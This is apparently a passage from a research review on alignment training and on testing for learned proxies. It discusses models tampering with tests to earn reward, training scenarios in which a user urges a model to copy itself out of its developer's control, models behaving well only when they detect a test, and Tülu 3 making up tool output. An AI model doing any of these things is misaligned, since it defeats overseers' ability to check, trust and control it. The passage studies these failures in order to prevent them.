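*Right in the Right Way* (2026) instead uses human demonstrations to supply information missing from the reward. While the model learns from the test results, a second network learns to tell the model's outputs from the demonstrations, and the model earns an extra reward for outputs that look like demonstrations. In Countdown-Code, the model rarely tampered with the tests, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained tampering, and it solved almost as many problems as a model trained on the true reward.

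This probably happens because, once the model tampers more often than the demonstrators, tampering becomes a sign that an output came from the model, so tampering earns less reward. The demonstrations change which outputs are rewarded, whereas importance weights would leave a flawed reward unchanged. The method still needs mostly good demonstrations in situations where tampering is possible.

### Broader alignment training

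The January 2026 proposal *Broadening the training set for alignment* would extend this kind of coverage to decisions with much higher stakes. Its author worries that developers train models on small tasks and hope the learned behaviour will carry over to such decisions. Training would include, for example, scenarios in which a user argues convincingly for secretly copying the model out of its developer's control, or the model concludes that its real goal differs from the one in its instructions. Developers would also vary irrelevant details so that the model doesn't tie the right decision to one style of scenario.

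These scenarios are counterexamples. In ordinary chats, "be helpful in the way that users usually like" rarely conflicts with "never help to evade human control", but in the first scenario it does.

The author admits that such training could amount to lying to the model. If most of a capable model's training rewards seeking power, but a few examples teach it to say it would never do so, the model might notice the conflict and disregard those examples. They would then have given the model a conclusion without changing what led it to disagree.

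One reader also objected that similar training had made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more aware of when it was being tested. The author agreed that this looked like bad news and suggested more varied scenarios. The risk is that an artificial-looking situation becomes a cue, like the fish in the recipes, and the model behaves well only when it detects the cue.

Another reader asked where the examples of good decisions would come from, and suggested that a process that could reliably produce them might be more useful than a model that imitates it. The author replied that training would take fewer resources than running that process for every decision, and would make the behaviour depend less on instructions that a capable model might not follow.

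There are also too many features to cover. One reader pointed out that extending the training data even slightly across so many dimensions would spread the examples extremely thinly, and the author had no firm account of which dimensions matter. Targeted counterexamples are easier to justify when developers have already found a particular proxy, as Murray and colleagues had.

### Testing within the training context

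To check whether a proxy remains, developers have to vary it in the contexts where the model learned it. For Tülu 3, this meant asking about true and false inventions in the same format. The test needs both, because a model that accepts every claim would pass if all the claims were true. A comparable test for GPT-4o would ask ordinary questions with the coding prompt, and also check whether the model writes secure code.

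Developers can also keep the task fixed and add only the suspected cue. Murray and colleagues did this with LaTeX, a notation for formulas. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of the prompts use LaTeX and 65% of the responses use a Python tool that Tülu 3 can't run. When the researchers added LaTeX to other maths problems without changing their meaning, the model tried to use the tool about 50% more often, made up the tool's output, and got more answers wrong.

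When Murray and colleagues rewrote logic questions in the style of a dataset that calls for short answers, Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 14%. The same change hardly affected Qwen2, which hadn't been trained on that dataset. This helps rule out the possibility that the new format is just harder.

Testing each cue with only one wording can miss a proxy. In 20 attempts per wording, Haiku 4.5 always said no to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Extra context can also hide a proxy. Tülu 3 rejected fewer true inventions when any earlier exchange came before the question, even if those exchanges were themselves rejections. Tests should therefore include both the bare format from training and realistic conversations.

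Detecting rare failures also requires many samples. If a cue produces misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, a test of 100 independent answers will include none about two-thirds of the time. A tester needs about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and more if only a few questions bring out the behaviour.

All of this is much easier with access to the training data. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that someone without the data would guess the right cues, and say that searching every possible trigger may be impractical. SURF can search without the data, but a developer who has the data can start from the contexts in which only one behaviour appears.
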